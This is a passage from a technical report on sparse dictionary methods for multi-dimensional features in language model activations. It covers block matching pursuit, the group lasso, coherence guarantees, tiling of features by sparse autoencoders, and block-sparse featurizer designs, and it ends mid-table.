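Rotating or reflecting a block's basis and coordinates together leaves its contribution unchanged, but can turn $z_g$ into any other vector of the same length. A penalty that does not depend on the choice of basis can therefore depend on $z_g$ only through its length. The number of active blocks and the sum of the lengths $\|z_g\|$ meet this requirement, but the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates does not.

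The argument applies when the researcher knows nothing about a feature except its subspace. A researcher who also knew where the seven weekdays lie in the subspace could penalise the points between them, and that penalty would depend on direction.

### Block matching pursuit

Minimising the penalised error exactly is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast in every case. *Block orthogonal matching pursuit* approximates the solution by choosing one block at a time:

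1. Set the residual $r$ to $x$, with no blocks chosen.
2. Compute the length $\|D_g^\top r\|$ for every block, and choose the block with the largest.
3. Fit the coordinates of all the chosen blocks to $x$ together by least squares. The new residual is $x$ minus this fit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $s$ blocks or the residual is no larger than the noise.

Step 3 fits the chosen blocks jointly because their subspaces overlap. If the method chooses the weekday block first, its initial coordinates include some leakage from the month, which the joint fit corrects once the month block is added. The fit also leaves the residual perpendicular to every chosen block, so the method never chooses the same block twice.

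### The group lasso

The *group lasso* considers all blocks at once. It replaces the count of active blocks with the sum of their lengths and minimises

$$\frac12\Big\|x - \sum_g D_g z_g\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_g \|z_g\| .$$

This function is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. A standard way to reach it alternates a correction with a shrinkage:

1. Start with every $z_g$ at zero.
2. Compute the residual $r$, and move each block to $u_g = z_g + \eta D_g^\top r$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
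3. Shorten each block by $\eta\lambda$, setting it to zero if it was shorter than that:
$$z_g = \max\!\left(1 - \frac{\eta\lambda}{\|u_g\|},\, 0\right) u_g .$$
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the coordinates stop changing.

The method converges if $\eta$ is at most $1/B$, where $B$ is the upper bound of the fusion frame with all weights equal to 1.

The shrinkage in step 3 changes a block's length but not its direction. With $\eta\lambda = 0.3$, Tuesday moves from $(0.62, 0.78)$ to $(0.44, 0.55)$ and stays at an angle of 51 degrees. The ordinary lasso penalises each coordinate separately, so it would subtract 0.3 from both and turn Tuesday to 56 degrees, about a tenth of the way to Wednesday. The group lasso still underestimates the strength of active features, but a final least-squares fit on the selected blocks can correct this.

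### A guarantee from coherence

Eldar and colleagues proved that both methods find the right blocks if the subspace coherence $\mu$ is small enough. (Their own measure, block-coherence, is $\mu/b$.) For orthonormal blocks and no noise, the condition is

$$s < \frac12\left(1 + \frac1\mu\right) .$$

For matching pursuit, a comparison of readings shows where this comes from. Let $a$ be the length of the longest active $z_g$. The reading of that block contains its own contribution, of length $a$, and leaks from $s-1$ other blocks, each of length at most $\mu a$. Its length is therefore at least $a - (s-1)\mu a$. An inactive block receives $s$ leaks and no contribution of its own, so its reading has length at most $s\mu a$. The method must choose an active block if

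$$1 - (s-1)\mu > s\mu ,$$

which rearranges to the condition above. After each fit, the residual is still a sum of contributions from the $s$ active blocks, so the comparison applies again. The method finds all of them in at most $s$ steps.

For the four planes in four dimensions whose cosines are all 0.577, the right-hand side is 1.37, so the guarantee covers one active plane. If that plane's contribution has length 1, its reading has length 1 and every other plane's reading has length 0.577. No method could identify two active planes here, because any two of the planes together span the whole space. Every activation is the sum of a point in the first plane and a point in the second, and also the sum of a point in the third and a point in the fourth.

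Treating each plane's basis vectors as one block gives a stronger guarantee than treating them separately. The same four planes have eight basis vectors, and the largest overlap between any two of these is also 0.577. The single-direction condition therefore allows only one active direction, which is too few for even one active plane, since a plane generally uses two.

### The guarantee at the size of a trained dictionary

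The following calculation is original to this report. Dalili and Mahdavi trained a dictionary of subspaces on activations from GPT-2 Small, with $G = 4096$ blocks of $b = 6$ directions in $d = 768$ dimensions. The dictionary uses 20 blocks for each activation. By the spectral bound, which follows from the floor on average overlap, no such set can have a coherence below about 0.087, so the guarantee covers at most 6 active blocks. A typical pair of random six-dimensional subspaces in this space has a largest cosine of about 0.15, which already lowers the limit to 3.

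Some blocks may span fewer than six dimensions, because Dalili and Mahdavi give every decoder column unit length but do not require the columns of a block to be perpendicular. Even if we keep only one line from each block, the 4,096 lines must have a coherence of at least 0.033, and restoring the other dimensions can only raise it. The guarantee therefore covers at most 15 active blocks, whatever their dimensions.

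The table also includes the dictionary that Dalili and Mahdavi trained on Mistral 7B, with 4,096 blocks of eight directions in 4,096 dimensions.

| Dictionary | Lowest possible $\mu$ | Active blocks covered | Active blocks used | $\mu$ needed to cover them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full blocks | 0.087 | 6 | 20 | below 0.026 |
| GPT-2, one line per block | 0.033 | 15 | 20 | below 0.026 |
| Mistral, full blocks | 0.041 | 12 | 10 | below 0.053 |

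The Mistral dictionary could satisfy the condition, but only if its subspaces were arranged nearly optimally. The largest cosine between two random eight-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 0.08, which is above the 0.053 that the condition allows.

Dalili and Mahdavi assume the condition in their theoretical model, but their GPT-2 dictionary cannot satisfy it, so the guarantee does not explain how anyone could read 20 blocks from one activation. Recovery may still succeed, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It allows for the worst case, in which all the leaks point the same way in the same inactive block.

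The number of active blocks covered grows only as the square root of $d$, because $\mu$ cannot fall much below $\sqrt{b/d}$ when there are many blocks. For 4,096 six-dimensional blocks, covering 20 active ones would take more than 6,650 dimensions. By comparison, the requirement $2sb \leq d$ for a unique answer would allow up to 64 active blocks in 768 dimensions.

### Block restricted isometry

An older condition considers the active blocks together instead of in pairs. The *block restricted isometry constant* is the smallest $\delta$ for which

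$$(1-\delta)\sum_{g \in S}\|z_g\|^2 \;\leq\; \Big\|\sum_{g \in S} D_g z_g\Big\|^2 \;\leq\; (1+\delta)\sum_{g \in S}\|z_g\|^2$$

holds for every set $S$ of a given size and all coordinates. If $\delta$ is small, any allowed set of active blocks behaves almost as if its subspaces were perpendicular.

Eldar and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the group lasso recovers every sufficiently sparse signal when $\delta$ is small, and that the result extends to noisy activations and those that only roughly fit the model. Certain random dictionaries have a small $\delta$ with very high probability, but computing $\delta$ for a particular trained dictionary is generally intractable. Coherence gives only the bound $\delta \leq (s-1)\mu$. With 20 active blocks and $\mu = 0.087$, the bound is 1.65, which is uninformative because $\delta$ has to be below 1.

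### Typical inputs

Ivanitskiy and colleagues study single directions that are either off or on with value 1. Their readout takes the inner product of the activation with every direction, subtracts a threshold and applies a ReLU. For real equiangular tight frames with more than $d+1$ directions, they calculate the largest number of active features for which this readout always identifies the active set. This equals the number given by the coherence condition, so the condition is not overcautious for this readout in the worst case, although most inputs are not worst cases.

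Typical inputs can be easier to decode than the worst case. With 50 such directions in 25 dimensions, the overlaps are all $1/7$ and the worst-case limit is three active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show an example with six active features in which a single threshold still separates them from the other 44.

They also prove a result for features that switch on independently. If the directions form a nearly tight frame with low coherence, the readout finds the active set with high probability for up to about $d/\log n$ active features, compared with about $\sqrt d$ in the worst case. But the theorem's constants matter at realistic sizes. For 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions with the smallest possible overlaps, and a 1% chance of failure, its formula covers an average of only 2.9 active features, while the worst-case result would cover 15. With ten directions per dimension, the average-case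 formula allows more active features than the worst-case one only above about 8,000 dimensions.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes the active set and makes the directions random instead. If all active features have value 1 and every reading must be correct to within $1/2$, the bound without noise is

$$d \geq 8 s \ln\frac{2n}{\delta_0} ,$$

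where $\delta_0$ is the chance of failure. For 4,096 directions, 768 dimensions and a 1% chance of failure, this allows seven active features. The closest pair among that many random directions has an overlap of about 0.19, for which the coherence condition allows three. The average-case result therefore doubles the limit for random directions, but it is still well below 20.

*Conditioning of Random Block Subdictionaries with Applications to Block-Sparse Recovery and Regression* (Bajwa, Duarte and Calderbank, 2013) gives an average-case result for subspaces, using the noiseless group lasso, which minimises the sum of the block lengths among all exact descriptions of $x$. It assumes that every set of $s$ blocks is equally likely to be active, that each coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, and that the directions of different blocks' codes are independent. For a tight fusion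 frame with low average overlap and a fixed $b$, the method then recovers up to about $d/\log(Gb)$ active blocks with high probability.

Tightness matters for recovery in the theorem by Bajwa and colleagues. If the coherence is below a fixed threshold, the number of recoverable blocks depends on the upper fusion frame bound $B$ and the average overlap, and moving the closest pair further apart does not increase it. In their experiments, with 500 blocks of ten directions in 858 dimensions, recovery got worse as $B$ increased, while overlaps between individual directions made little difference. For typical inputs, even coverage may therefore matter more than a good packing.

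However, the theorem does not give a usable number for GPT-2 either. The proof requires a sum of several terms to be at most $1/4$, but one of those terms, $48\,\mu\log(Gb)$, is about 42 for the GPT-2 dictionary even at the lowest possible coherence.

A rough estimate, also original to this report, better indicates what to expect. It assumes 4,096 random six-dimensional subspaces in 768 dimensions, 20 of them active, with codes of length 1 in random directions. The leaks into an inactive block partly cancel and typically add up to a length of 0.4. The largest reading is about 0.8 among the 4,076 inactive blocks and about 1.3 among the active ones. Matching pursuit should therefore choose an active block at the first step, and the leaks shrink as it removes each contribution. It would usually find all 20 active blocks, more than three times as many as the guarantee covers even for the best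 arrangement.

Choosing the 20 largest readings in a single pass, as trained encoders typically do, would be less reliable. The smallest active reading would also be about 0.8, so this method would often confuse active and inactive blocks. Weaker features would be even harder to find this way, whereas matching pursuit can find them after removing the stronger ones.

Both this estimate and the theorem for subspaces treat the active set as random, but features in text occur in related groups. Vompa notes that features which often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. This overlap can help when both are present, but it makes an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July" harder to recover.

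## How dictionaries of directions represent a multi-dimensional feature

The recovery methods above start from known subspaces, but most trained dictionaries contain only single directions. Such a dictionary needs several directions to represent a feature that fills a multi-dimensional subspace. The number needed depends mainly on how many can be active at once.

### Covering a circle

Suppose a dictionary has to represent every point on a circle of radius 1, and only one direction may be active at a time, with a positive or negative coefficient. Each direction accounts for the points near one line through the centre. With $N$ evenly spaced lines, the points farthest from any line are at an angle of $\pi/2N$ from the nearest one, so the largest error is $\sin(\pi/2N)$. Keeping this error below 10% of the radius takes 16 directions, and keeping it below 1% takes 158. If coefficients cannot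 be negative, each direction covers only half a line, so keeping the error below 10% takes 32 directions.

If two directions can be active at once, two perpendicular directions represent every point in the plane exactly. With nonnegative coefficients, three directions 120 degrees apart are enough, because every point lies between two of them.

Dalili and Mahdavi generalise this contrast to a feature of dimension $b$. Let $t$ be the length of the feature's contribution, $\varepsilon$ the largest error allowed, and $k$ the number of directions that may be active together. For $k < b$, the dictionary needs at least

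$$N \;\geq\; C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(b-k)/k}$$

directions, where $C$ is a positive constant that does not depend on $\varepsilon$. The proof counts subspaces. There are at most about $N^k$ ways to choose the active directions, and each choice spans at most $k$ dimensions. The share of the feature's sphere that lies within $\varepsilon$ of such a span is at most proportional to $(\varepsilon/t)^{b-k}$. All the spans together have to cover the feature's values, so $N^k$ must be at least proportional to $(t/\varepsilon)^{b-k}$, and taking the $k$th root gives the bound.

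For a six-dimensional feature with one active direction, the exponent is 5, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 32. The exponent falls to 1 with three active directions and to 0.2 with five. With six active directions, a basis of six directions represents the feature exactly.

The theorem assumes that the feature's values fill a solid patch of the sphere in its subspace, but the values of many documented features do not. The seven weekdays are seven points, so seven directions represent them exactly, even if only one is active at a time. The character-count feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku spans about six dimensions but is a curve, so the number of single directions needed to cover it grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, as it does for a circle. The steep exponents therefore apply only to features with a high intrinsic dimension, not to every feature that spans many dimensions.

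### Why an ℓ1 penalty favours extra directions

The covering bound gives the number of directions a dictionary needs, but training may add more. Many sparse autoencoders use an *ℓ1 penalty*, which adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients to the reconstruction error. Take a plane with two perpendicular directions, a point at 45 degrees with length 1, and $\lambda = 0.1$. The best code shrinks both coordinates from 0.71 to 0.61, and the total loss (half the squared error plus the penalty) is 0.131. With a third direction at 45 degrees, a single coefficient of 0.9 can represent the point, for a loss of 0.095. The third direction lowers this point's loss by 28%, even though it doesn't let the dictionary represent anything new. Points near the axes can still be represented without it, so their loss doesn't rise and the average loss falls.

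Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this happens for any added direction within the subspace, unless it is a copy of a basis direction or its opposite. They assume the feature's values are spread evenly over a sphere of radius $t$ and that $\lambda < t/\sqrt{b}$. They also show that a basis padded with duplicates is not a stable resting point for training, because rotating a duplicate by an arbitrarily small angle lowers the loss.

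Both results concern one feature in isolation and assume the best possible code for each input, whereas a trained encoder has to compute every code with one fixed formula. The ℓ1 result also does not cover *TopK* dictionaries, which keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients and set the rest to zero, because they do not penalize the size of a coefficient. The covering bound applies to them only if fewer than $b$ directions are available for the feature.

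Dalili and Mahdavi used synthetic data to test how TopK training behaves when the dictionary can use fewer directions at a time. Each input combined four of 256 features, each with 1 to 16 dimensions, in a 768-dimensional space. The dictionary had 4,096 directions and could use either 64 or 32 at a time. For each feature, they counted the directions that supplied 90% of the dictionary's contribution within the feature's subspace.

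| Feature dimension | Directions, budget 64 | Directions, budget 32 | Variance explained, budget 64 | Variance explained, budget 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 | 92.6% | 47.1% |

In nine of the ten cases, the dictionary used about two directions per dimension, one for each sign. For 16-dimensional features, halving the budget to 32 raised the number of directions from 31.8 to 646.8. If the features' dimensions are spread evenly over their range, four active features have about 34 dimensions in total, so a budget of 32 is slightly too small. The shortage affected only the largest features.

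The jump is not a clean example of tiling, in which many directions each cover part of one feature. The 647 directions explained less than half of the variance, and most of them probably served several features, since the dictionary had too few directions to give each large feature its own 647. The other rows don't show that TopK dictionaries avoid tiling either, because under the same assumption about dimensions, this dictionary had only about two directions per feature dimension in total, which left almost none to spare.

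### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a curved feature:

- In *capture*, a small fixed group of directions, no larger than the feature's span dimension, reconstructs every point on the shape.
- In *shattering*, different directions cover different regions, with little overlap. One direction might be active only on Tuesdays and another only on Wednesdays.
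- In *dilution*, several directions are active at each point, and neighbouring points share many of them, but no small group accounts for the whole shape.

A theorem guarantees that a dictionary of directions captures a shape under four conditions. The shape must lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace that some $k$ of the directions span exactly. The largest overlap between any two directions in the dictionary must be below $1/(2k-1)$. The reconstruction error must be small, and the codes must come from an idealised method such as matching pursuit. For a circle, where $k=2$, the limit on overlap is $1/3$. Neighbouring directions in the 16-line covering overlap by 0.98, and even three directions at 120 degrees overlap by $1/2$, so the theorem does not apply to tiled dictionaries. It shows that directions can capture a curved feature, but not that training will find such a solution.

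The synthetic experiment used 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. Each input combined four shapes, and the TopK dictionaries had 512 directions, with budgets of 3 to 25 active directions per input. At the smallest budgets, unrelated shapes shared directions. At the largest, many redundant directions were active at each point. Capture was measured by how well each shape could be reconstructed using only as many directions as the dimension of its span. It peaked at a budget of 4, but it cannot have been complete there, because four shapes together span about ten dimensions on average. The pattern of directions active together separated the shapes most cleanly at budgets of about 8 to 16, which better matches those ten dimensions.

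Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of dictionary, with 32,768 or 65,536 directions, on the layer of Llama-3.1-8B where they had plotted ages, temperatures, days and colours. Reconstruction kept improving as they allowed more directions per feature, and levelled off only when that number was well above the feature's span dimension. They conclude that these dictionaries dilute the features. Some extra directions are unavoidable when coefficients cannot be negative, because two directions then cover only a wedge of the plane and cannot represent a full circle around the origin. A fairer standard for capture would be about two directions per dimension.

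The individual directions are often easy to interpret. Among the directions for years, some respond to the final digit and become active once a decade, while others respond to the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a less technical account of the same research, uses the example of temperature. A direction labelled "Cold weather and its effects" covers one end of the curve, and another, for extreme heat, covers the other end. Dalili and Mahdavi found a similar spread for months in a published dictionary for Mistral 7B. Of the 77 directions they selected for responding to month names, the 12 that dominated the ring of months accounted for only 28% of the set's activity.

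### Finding the directions that belong together

If a feature is spread over many directions, a researcher has to find the whole group to see the feature's shape. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping directions with high cosine similarity. This works when the directions that cover a feature are close together, but two directions that span a plane may be perpendicular, and directions that cover opposite sides of a circle point in opposite ways.

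Bhalla and colleagues group directions by when they are active instead. Simple co-occurrence counts are misleading, because a direction that is active on most inputs co-occurs with everything, and two directions can co-occur only because both depend on a third. The *Ising model*, borrowed from the physics of magnets, separates these effects. Let $a_i$ be $+1$ if direction $i$ is active and $-1$ if it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

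$$p(a) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, a_i a_j + \sum_i h_i\, a_i\Big) .$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often direction $i$ is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the link that remains between directions $i$ and $j$ once the states of all the others are known, and it is zero exactly when there is none. Captured features should give positive couplings, because their directions are active together. Shattered features should give negative couplings, because, for example, the Wednesday direction is less likely to be active when the Tuesday direction is. Diluted features give a mixture of positive and negative couplings.

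The procedure has four steps:

1. Record which directions are active on each of many inputs.
2. Fit the couplings by predicting each direction's state from the states of the others.
3. Divide the directions into groups with strong couplings, whether positive or negative.
4. Keep the groups whose codes vary mainly in a few dimensions.

In the synthetic experiment, the groups matched the true shapes. For Llama, Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on three directions each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one direction is active when the other is) separated the three features most clearly, while cosine similarity failed to separate them. This test was small, with only nine directions. Applied to a whole dictionary, the procedure recovered temperature, colour and political bias, and found a previously unknown shape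 for measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

Diluted features, the kind that real dictionaries seem to produce, are the hardest to regroup because their mixed couplings do not form clear communities. Rare features are also difficult to regroup. Two unrelated directions that are each active on 0.1% of tokens would coincide on only one token in a million, so it takes a sample of several million tokens to detect that two such rare directions never coincide. Bhalla and colleagues describe regrouping as a workaround until dictionaries treat shapes as units from the start.

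### What tiling does to large dictionaries

Every direction spent on tiling a common feature is unavailable for a rarer one. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model training as a problem of dividing $N$ directions among features. If feature $i$ is present in a fraction $p_i$ of inputs and receives $n_i$ directions, the expected loss is

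$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N .$$

For a simple on-off feature, the first direction removes most of the loss and further ones are useless. A dictionary of $N$ directions then finds the $N$ most common features. For a feature that tiling represents better and better, suppose instead that the loss falls gradually, as $n^{-\beta}$, and that the frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. At the best division, one more direction is equally useful everywhere, which gives

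$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta} .$$

If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta < \alpha$, the most common features take up a fixed share of the directions no matter how large the dictionary is, and the number found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times larger finds about five times as many features. Even when only the most common feature could be tiled, a dictionary of 100 million directions found just 3 million features in a simulation with $\beta$ far below $\alpha$.

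Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries behave this way. For hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, they measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05, low enough to cause the problem for most plausible values of $\alpha$. To estimate $\alpha$, they ranked the directions in two dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 by how often they were active, and the frequencies fell with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 on logarithmic axes. They took this to mean an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative, which would avoid the problem. Neither estimate of $\alpha$ is reliable, because tiling would itself change how often each direction is active.

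The shapes of the features give a better reason for optimism. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two directions per dimension, and the dictionaries no longer tiled the feature. Real features do vary in strength, as the cones found by Engels and colleagues show.

The encoder probably explains the change. In the dictionaries they tested, a direction is active when a weighted sum of the activation exceeds a fixed threshold. On a circle of constant radius, a high threshold makes the direction active only on a short arc. If the radius varies, a threshold that gives a short arc at radius 2 leaves the direction inactive everywhere at radius 0.5. A TopK dictionary has no fixed threshold. It ranks the directions against each other, so the one closest in angle can be active at every radius. The weekday plots by Bhalla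 and colleagues fit this explanation, since TopK directions divided the space by angle while ℓ1 directions divided it along straight boundaries. The reassuring result may therefore not extend to TopK dictionaries.

### Reproducibility across training runs

If several sets of directions can represent the same subspace equally well, training runs with different random seeds could learn different sets, and the subspace would be more reproducible than the directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested this with 96 TopK dictionaries trained on the same GPT-2 activations. They counted a direction as recurring in another run if that run had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a direction recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but most directions recurred in either nearly all of them or almost none.

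The directions that almost never recurred were active less than half as often as the stable ones, mostly on word fragments, punctuation and similar surface patterns. Removing them affected reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing a quarter as many stable directions. Together, they occupied fewer dimensions than the stable directions, and the subspace they spanned in one run closely matched the one they spanned in another. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that training runs with different seeds often learn different bases within a shared region.

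That region is much larger than a typical multi-dimensional feature. Its effective dimension is 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500. The matching rule also makes it unlikely that rotated bases of small subspaces cause the instability. Suppose two runs each cover the same plane with four directions, along two perpendicular axes and their opposites. However the axes are rotated, every direction is within 45 degrees of one from the other run, so their cosine is at least 0.707 and they count as a match. Rotating the weekday plane's axes would therefore not make its directions unstable by this measure. In six dimensions, about half of the directions would still match by chance, and the share falls to 3% at around 16 dimensions.

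Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that directions in crowded parts of TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70m recurred across seeds more often than isolated ones. Ranking directions by crowding alone placed a stable direction above an unstable one 82% of the time. This pattern does not follow from the shared-subspace account. The researchers had expected crowded directions to vary between seeds, because a crowded region seems to offer more freedom to rotate.

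A direction in a crowded region could match a neighbour by accident, so Lim and colleagues also compared when the matched directions were active. The median correlation was 0.90, and it was highest in the most crowded regions. For the second-best match, the median was at most 0.03. The runs had therefore found the same detectors, rather than arbitrary directions in the same subspace. We would expect this if a feature's values cluster, because seven separate weekdays fix the position of seven directions, while an evenly filled circle would leave them free to rotate. The seeds shared the order of training data, which probably made the runs more alike.

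Some instability also comes from too little training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of dictionary, the share of directions that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million training tokens to 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference with 5 million. In Lim and colleagues' dictionaries, 15% of the classifiable directions were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. Instability that more data removes does not need a subspace explanation.

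Bhalla and colleagues give more direct evidence about individual shapes. They compared different types of dictionary and found that both the directions and their activity on random text agreed only weakly. The activity agreed strongly on points from one known shape, such as the circle formed by the days of the week. But any dictionary that reconstructs those points well must preserve most of their geometry, so this agreement does not show that each dictionary set aside a subspace for the feature.

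### When local detectors are good enough

Good reconstruction is another reason to keep single directions. Directions that tile a circle preserve its shape, and a point's position on it can be read from which directions are active. Brains appear to use similar codes. Bhalla and colleagues compare tiling to place cells in the hippocampus. Each place cell fires when an animal is in one part of its surroundings, and together the cells indicate where the animal is.

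A local detector is also more convenient than a subspace for many purposes. As Olah pointed out, testing for Tuesday takes only a Tuesday direction. Someone who has only the weekday plane must still find which angle in it corresponds to Tuesday. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that a learned subspace does not come with meaningful coordinates.

Reproducibility is not a decisive objection either. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the directions from several runs, kept those that recurred most often, and briefly trained a new dictionary from them, which explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. The redundancy in existing dictionaries may also be modest. When Dalili and Mahdavi clustered similar directions in published dictionaries, the typical cluster had 1.7 directions per dimension for Mistral and 2.2 for GPT-2, though clustering by similarity can miss directions that represent the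 same feature but are far apart.

Goodfire still considers directions useful for decomposing activations, as long as researchers keep their limits in mind. In steering, strengthening a single local direction can push an activation off the curve instead of along it. Local directions also require more detectors when a feature varies in more than one way. Colours differ in both hue and lightness, so each local detector has to respond to a particular combination of the two, and doubling the resolution takes about four times as many detectors, compared with twice as many for a circle.

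## Dictionaries of subspaces and how they compare with dictionaries of directions

Researchers can train a dictionary whose units are subspaces from the start, instead of regrouping directions after training. The dictionary has $G$ blocks of $b$ directions each, and the directions in a block switch on or off together. One block could then represent the whole circle of weekdays, with the position inside the block giving the day. Several groups proposed such designs in 2026.

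### From an activation to its reconstruction

Most of the designs handle an activation $x$ in three steps:

1. An encoder computes $b$ coordinates for every block, $u_g = E_g x$, where $E_g$ is a $b \times d$ matrix.
2. A selection rule compares the lengths $\|u_g\|$ and keeps the longest blocks. Their coordinates become $z_g$, and every other block gets $z_g = 0$.
3. A decoder adds up the contributions of the active blocks, $\hat{x} = \sum_g D_g z_g$.

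Training adjusts the matrices so that $\hat{x}$ approximates $x$. With $b = 1$, the result is a TopK dictionary of single directions that allows negative coefficients.

The selection rule depends only on length because, as with the block penalty, no basis within a subspace is special. The coordinates can be negative, since a planar block restricted to nonnegative coordinates would cover only a quarter of its plane.

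Fel and colleagues call these dictionaries *block-sparse featurizers* (BSFs) and built three versions:

- The *vanilla BSF* learns $E_g$ and $D_g$ separately and keeps the $s$ longest blocks.
- The *Grassmannian BSF* also keeps the $s$ longest blocks, but the columns of each $D_g$ must be perpendicular unit vectors. It encodes with the same matrix, $E_g = \gamma D_g^\top$, where $\gamma$ is one learned scale for all blocks.
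- The *group-lasso BSF* applies the group lasso's shrinkage step once, with a learned threshold for each block, and adds the group-lasso penalty to the training loss. The number of active blocks can therefore vary between inputs.

All three encode in a single pass, which is faster than matching pursuit but less reliable.

The *subspace-aware sparse autoencoder* (SASA) of Dalili and Mahdavi resembles the vanilla BSF, with an added penalty on the dimensions each block uses. Apart from a term that revives unused coordinates, its loss is

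$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_g \|D_g E_g\|_* .$$

The matrix $D_g E_g$ maps an activation to block $g$'s contribution, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the *nuclear norm*, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Every direction in which a block responds adds to this sum. If an eight-dimensional block represented only the weekday circle, the penalty would push six of its singular values towards zero.

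Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a single feature whose values are spread evenly over a sphere, the best solution puts the whole feature in one block, provided the block is large enough and the penalty is not too strong. In the same setting, an ℓ1 penalty on single directions favours adding more directions. The theorem allows only one active block, so it does not cover sums of features.

On synthetic sums, the penalty worked only partly. Dalili and Mahdavi measured a block's rank by counting the squared singular values needed to reach 90% of their total. The penalty lowered this number from 7.1 to 4.2 for ten-dimensional blocks matched to one-dimensional features, but only from 8.1 to 7.9 for those matched to eight-dimensional features. It removed more dimensions when the feature needed fewer, but a block's rank can still greatly overstate the dimension of its feature.

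Francel's SMixAE, another 2026 design for language models, has a more complex encoder. As Fel and colleagues describe it, the encoder applies a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers, and then compresses the result to $b$ coordinates for each block. SMixAE selects the longest blocks across a whole batch of activations, so some inputs get more blocks than others.

A different assumption underlies the *mixture of factor analyzers* (MFA), which Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied to language models. An MFA divides activation space into regions, each with a centre $\mu_k$ and a low-dimensional subspace of its own. An activation from region $k$ has the form

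$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon ,$$

where $z$ is a list of Gaussian coordinates and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Training makes the observed activations as probable as possible. For a new activation, the model computes the probability $R_k(x)$ that it came from region $k$ and its expected coordinates $\hat{z}_k$ there. The reconstruction is a weighted average over regions:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_k R_k(x)\,\big(\mu_k + W_k \hat{z}_k\big), \qquad \sum_k R_k(x) = 1 .$$

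Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures of factor analyzers (MFAs) on activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with up to 32,000 regions of ten dimensions each. Some regions covered a single word, such as "in", in varying contexts, and others covered a broad theme, such as films or emotions.

### Where the designs match a fusion frame

The Grassmannian BSF is the closest match. Its decoder is a list of orthonormal bases, so each block gives a projection $P_g = D_g D_g^\top$, and all blocks have equal weight. The reconstruction is

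$$\hat{x} = \gamma \sum_{g \text{ active}} P_g x .$$

If every block were active, the sum would be the fusion frame operator applied to $x$, and a tight fusion frame would return $x$ exactly with $\gamma = d/(Gb)$. In practice only a few blocks are active on any input, so the reconstruction loss never involves the sum over all blocks and does not directly reward tightness.

Using one matrix for both encoding and decoding causes reconstruction errors when active blocks overlap. Suppose the $xy$ and $yz$ planes are active and $x = (3,1,2)$. The two projections add up to $(3,2,2)$, which counts the shared $y$ coordinate twice, and no single scale $\gamma$ can correct that. A joint least-squares fit would correct it, and a separately learned encoder can reduce it.

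In the vanilla BSF and SASA, the columns of a block span a subspace but need not be perpendicular, so $D_g D_g^\top$ need not be the projection onto that subspace. Constructing the fusion frame therefore requires first computing an orthonormal basis for each block. The columns of $W_k$ in an MFA also span a subspace, but this subspace describes variation around a centre, and the model treats the regions as alternatives instead of adding their contributions.

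None of these methods enforces tightness or a minimum distance between blocks. The nuclear norm and the orthonormality condition each act within a single block. In the Grassmannian BSF, double counting discourages overlap between blocks that are often active together, but it does not separate blocks that are never active together.

### Recovering known shapes

Fel and colleagues tested the designs on the synthetic data from their least-squares simulation, in which each input was a noiseless sum of four of 128 features. Half of the features were line segments, and the rest were circles, disks, spheres, helices and other shapes spanning two or three dimensions. For each feature, they found the block whose activity best predicted the feature's presence and measured the share of variance ($R^2$) in the feature's contribution that this block alone reconstructed. For the dictionary of single directions,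 they used as many of its best-fitting directions as the feature has dimensions.

| Method | $R^2$ as published | $R^2$ after changes by Fel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Three BSFs | 0.93 to 0.97 | – |
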